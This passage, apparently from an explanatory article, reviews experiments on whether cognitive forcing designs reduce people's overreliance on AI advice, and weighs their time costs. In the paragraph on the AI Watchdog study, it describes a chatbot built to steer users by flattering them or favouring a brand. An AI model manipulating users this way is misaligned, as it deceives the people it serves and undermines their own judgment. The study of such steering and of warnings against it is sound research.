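Later work raises a clearer concern about advice on request, which is that some people rarely ask for it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, collected decisions from 142 people who prescribed exercise with several kinds of AI help. People with a low need for cognition seldom asked for optional help, while those with a high need were more than twice as eager to see it. Someone who never asks is in effect working without AI. They avoid wrong advice but also miss right advice, and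 an average rate of overreliance would not reflect the advice they missed.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on psychiatric decisions in which Shrika Vejandla and colleagues tested three forcing designs with 373 people judging the risk of violence. The designs did not reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In the alien puzzles, however, need for cognition did not significantly predict who followed a lot of poor advice.

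### Answering twice

In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) adapted the own-answer-first design to generative AI. They gave 130 people the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show, each with five possible answers. One group worked alone. Another could click on three ready-made ChatGPT prompts from the start. The third could first answer alone, then saw the same puzzle again with the prompts. The researchers call this last design a nudge because people were free to skip the first step, though almost nobody did.

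| Group | Correct answers | Prompts used per person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 33% | – |
| AI available from the start | 49% | 0.63 |
| Own answer first, then AI | 38% at first, 67% finally | 1.33 |

People who tried the puzzle before consulting ChatGPT used it about twice as much and did better. This is good evidence that a first attempt can make people more willing to consult a chatbot, perhaps because they discover that the puzzle is harder than it looks. But ChatGPT's replies were always correct, so using it more was likely to improve people's results. The experiment shows a remedy for underreliance, but if the replies had been wrong, the extra use might have doubled the harm.

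The evidence for a difference between the two groups with AI is also fairly weak (p = 0.029, not corrected for multiple comparisons). Each person solved only two puzzles. The two-step group saw both puzzles twice, so some people may have improved just by looking again. A group that answered twice without AI would show how much a second look helps.

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer doesn't reliably protect them when the AI is wrong. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each made 20 decisions about meals for managing diabetes, always answering alone first. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 94 of 203 right first answers (46 per cent). When it was right, they corrected 200 of 481 wrong first answers (42 per cent). They changed their minds at about the same rate in both cases, so answering first did little to help them tell good advice from bad.

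### Gaps to fill and questions to answer

A designer can also leave out part of an explanation, rather than delay it, so that people have to reconstruct the rest. Sander de Jong and colleagues tested such partial explanations in 2025, in experiments with 264 and 210 people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that people who saw part of the AI's solution followed fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but those who saw the complete solution followed fewer still. The advantage of the complete solution fits the maze experiments, in which people rejected more wrong advice when the explanation made the advice easier to check.

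Asking people questions about the advice has not worked well so far. Chen, Luo and Sra compared six additions to the AI's answer, with 18 people using each. Text explanations, confidence levels and a chart of the AI's past performance each improved accuracy. Two other designs asked people to think about the advice, either by rating their own confidence and the AI's or by answering questions that the AI generated. Chen, Luo and Sra report that these encouraged reflection but may have lowered both accuracy and trust. The groups were small, so this result is only suggestive. Everyone had also already answered alone, which is another form of forcing, so the study did not test the questions by themselves.

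*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* tested questions meant to make people think before accepting longer AI output. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a control group had no questions.

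People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the "what if" questions (p = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from the control group, which had no questions, so looking for assumptions may have helped, the "what if" questions may have done harm, or both. However, in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people, the assumptions group was less likely than the control group to judge drafts correctly. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

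In the AI Watchdog experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave 150 people a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. An animated dog on the screen could warn them when it detected steering. People followed 71.7 per cent of the steered recommendations without the dog and 53.7 per cent when it warned them at the time. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0 per cent. That figure did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the written response may have made the warning less effective or made no difference, but there is no sign that it helped.

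Other ways of interrupting people have worked better. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, people judged arguments more accurately when the AI framed its explanation as a question. In the other, people were two to three times more likely to make an informed security decision when the software briefly blocked a risky action. The term *cognitive forcing* is applied loosely to different designs, so success with one is weak evidence that another will work.

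### Is it surprising that thinking helps?

In a 2022 blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman wrote that results like these disappointed her and made her want to ask, "all you have to do is interrupt people to improve their ..." If people do better when a pop-up makes them stop, they probably weren't thinking much beforehand, and we learn little from the experiment about how to help people who are already thinking. Hullman expects the harder problems to involve people who reason deliberately but from mistaken beliefs.

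Hullman allows that the research may still be worthwhile, because a simple interruption could have a large effect on an important problem. A follow-up comment under the post, apparently also by Hullman, suggests that cognitive forcing would be better used as a baseline that more elaborate designs should have to beat, since it shows how much people improve just by paying attention.

If a pause alone reduces overreliance, researchers would need to test explanations differently. Suppose that a plain pause reduces overreliance by 14 points, and that a pause followed by a new kind of explanation reduces it by 16. The explanation has then added only two points. Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment can't separate these contributions because it never combined a pause with a recommendation that had no explanation.

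The failures also answer part of the objection. Making people stop doesn't always improve their decisions, since it didn't in the psychiatric experiment or with the written responses to the dog. It isn't obvious in advance which interruptions will lead people to think about the right thing.

### When the extra time is worth it

An interruption has to improve decisions by enough to repay the time it takes. In the meal experiment, forcing added about 19 points of accuracy when the advice was wrong and cost about 5 when it was right. If people reacted in the same way to a better or worse AI, the overall change in accuracy would be

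19 × p − 5 × (1 − p)

percentage points, where p is the share of advice that is wrong. At the experiment's 25 per cent, this comes to one point. Forcing breaks even when the AI is wrong about 21 per cent of the time, and below that it lowers accuracy. The real break-even point could be quite different, since people probably resist a good AI less than a poor one, but an interruption is clearly a worse bargain when there are few errors to catch.

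Forcing people to think also takes time. A 30-second wait before each of 100 decisions adds up to 50 minutes and, at the experiment's error rate, would produce one extra right answer. That isn't worthwhile for choosing lunch, but it could be in a hospital, where accepting wrong advice may do far more harm than rejecting right advice. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm, then on the same figures, and ignoring the time, forcing would be worthwhile even if the AI were wrong in only one case in twenty.

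A designer can save time by interrupting people only when the AI is likely to be wrong. If the clerk's confidence scores are accurate, advice at 91 per cent confidence is wrong 9 per cent of the time, and interrupting the clerk would lower accuracy by nearly three percentage points. Interrupting would raise accuracy by nearly five points when confidence is 60 per cent, because that advice is wrong 40 per cent of the time. The bank should interrupt the clerk only for the lower-confidence advice. With that policy, each extra correct decision would take about 11 minutes of waiting.

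Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had software choose what kind of help a person received with each decision. They used reinforcement learning, a method that learns from recorded outcomes which action works best in each situation. The choice depended on the AI's certainty, the person's need for cognition and an estimate of what the person already knew. The options included showing a recommendation with an explanation, showing only the explanation, and offering help on request.

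In experiments with 316 and 964 people, those who received help chosen to maximise accuracy made more accurate decisions than those who received any other kind of support, including the usual recommendation and explanation on every decision. This is the strongest result for any of the newer designs, and it came from varying the help rather than making everyone think harder on every decision. Help chosen to maximise learning worked less well, beating the accuracy-focused help only among people with a low need for cognition in the first experiment.

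### Interrupting people who have no time

The people most likely to need an interruption have the least time for one. A 30-second wait would take all the time the clerk has for an application. If the bank adds a pause but expects the same number of decisions per hour, the clerk will most likely keep up by spending less time on the files.

The pause can be useful if the clerk can read the file while the advice is hidden, just as people in the meal experiment could study the photograph while they waited. But a clerk who spends 20 of the 30 seconds on the file has only 10 left to compare it with the AI's reasons. That may be enough time to notice a disagreement but not to resolve it. In the alien puzzles, people under the timer followed poor advice less often when they answered first, but they also had another 20 seconds to revise their answers.

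Interruptions can also add to mental load. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe brain-imaging research in which people disregarded security warnings that arrived in the middle of another task, because the two competed for attention. They took much more notice of the same warnings at quieter moments. People also get used to repeated warnings. *Who Does What*, a paper on language models' roles in decisions, mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians and cites work in which cognitive forcing made people depend more on automation. A bank that interrupts its clerks on every application may teach them to click through the interruptions.

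Some designs require no extra time. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental-health emergencies. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often if the emergency involved an African-American or Muslim man. When a biased AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions were as unbiased as they were without AI. People who saw only the flag still had to decide for themselves, as in the meal experiments where Gajos and Mamykina removed the recommendation.

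However, neither group had a deadline or a second task, and a busy clerk might come to treat a flag as a recommendation. None of the other forcing experiments gave people a second task either. A pause could give a distracted clerk more time, but it won't free the working memory needed to use that time if the customer is still reading out an account number.
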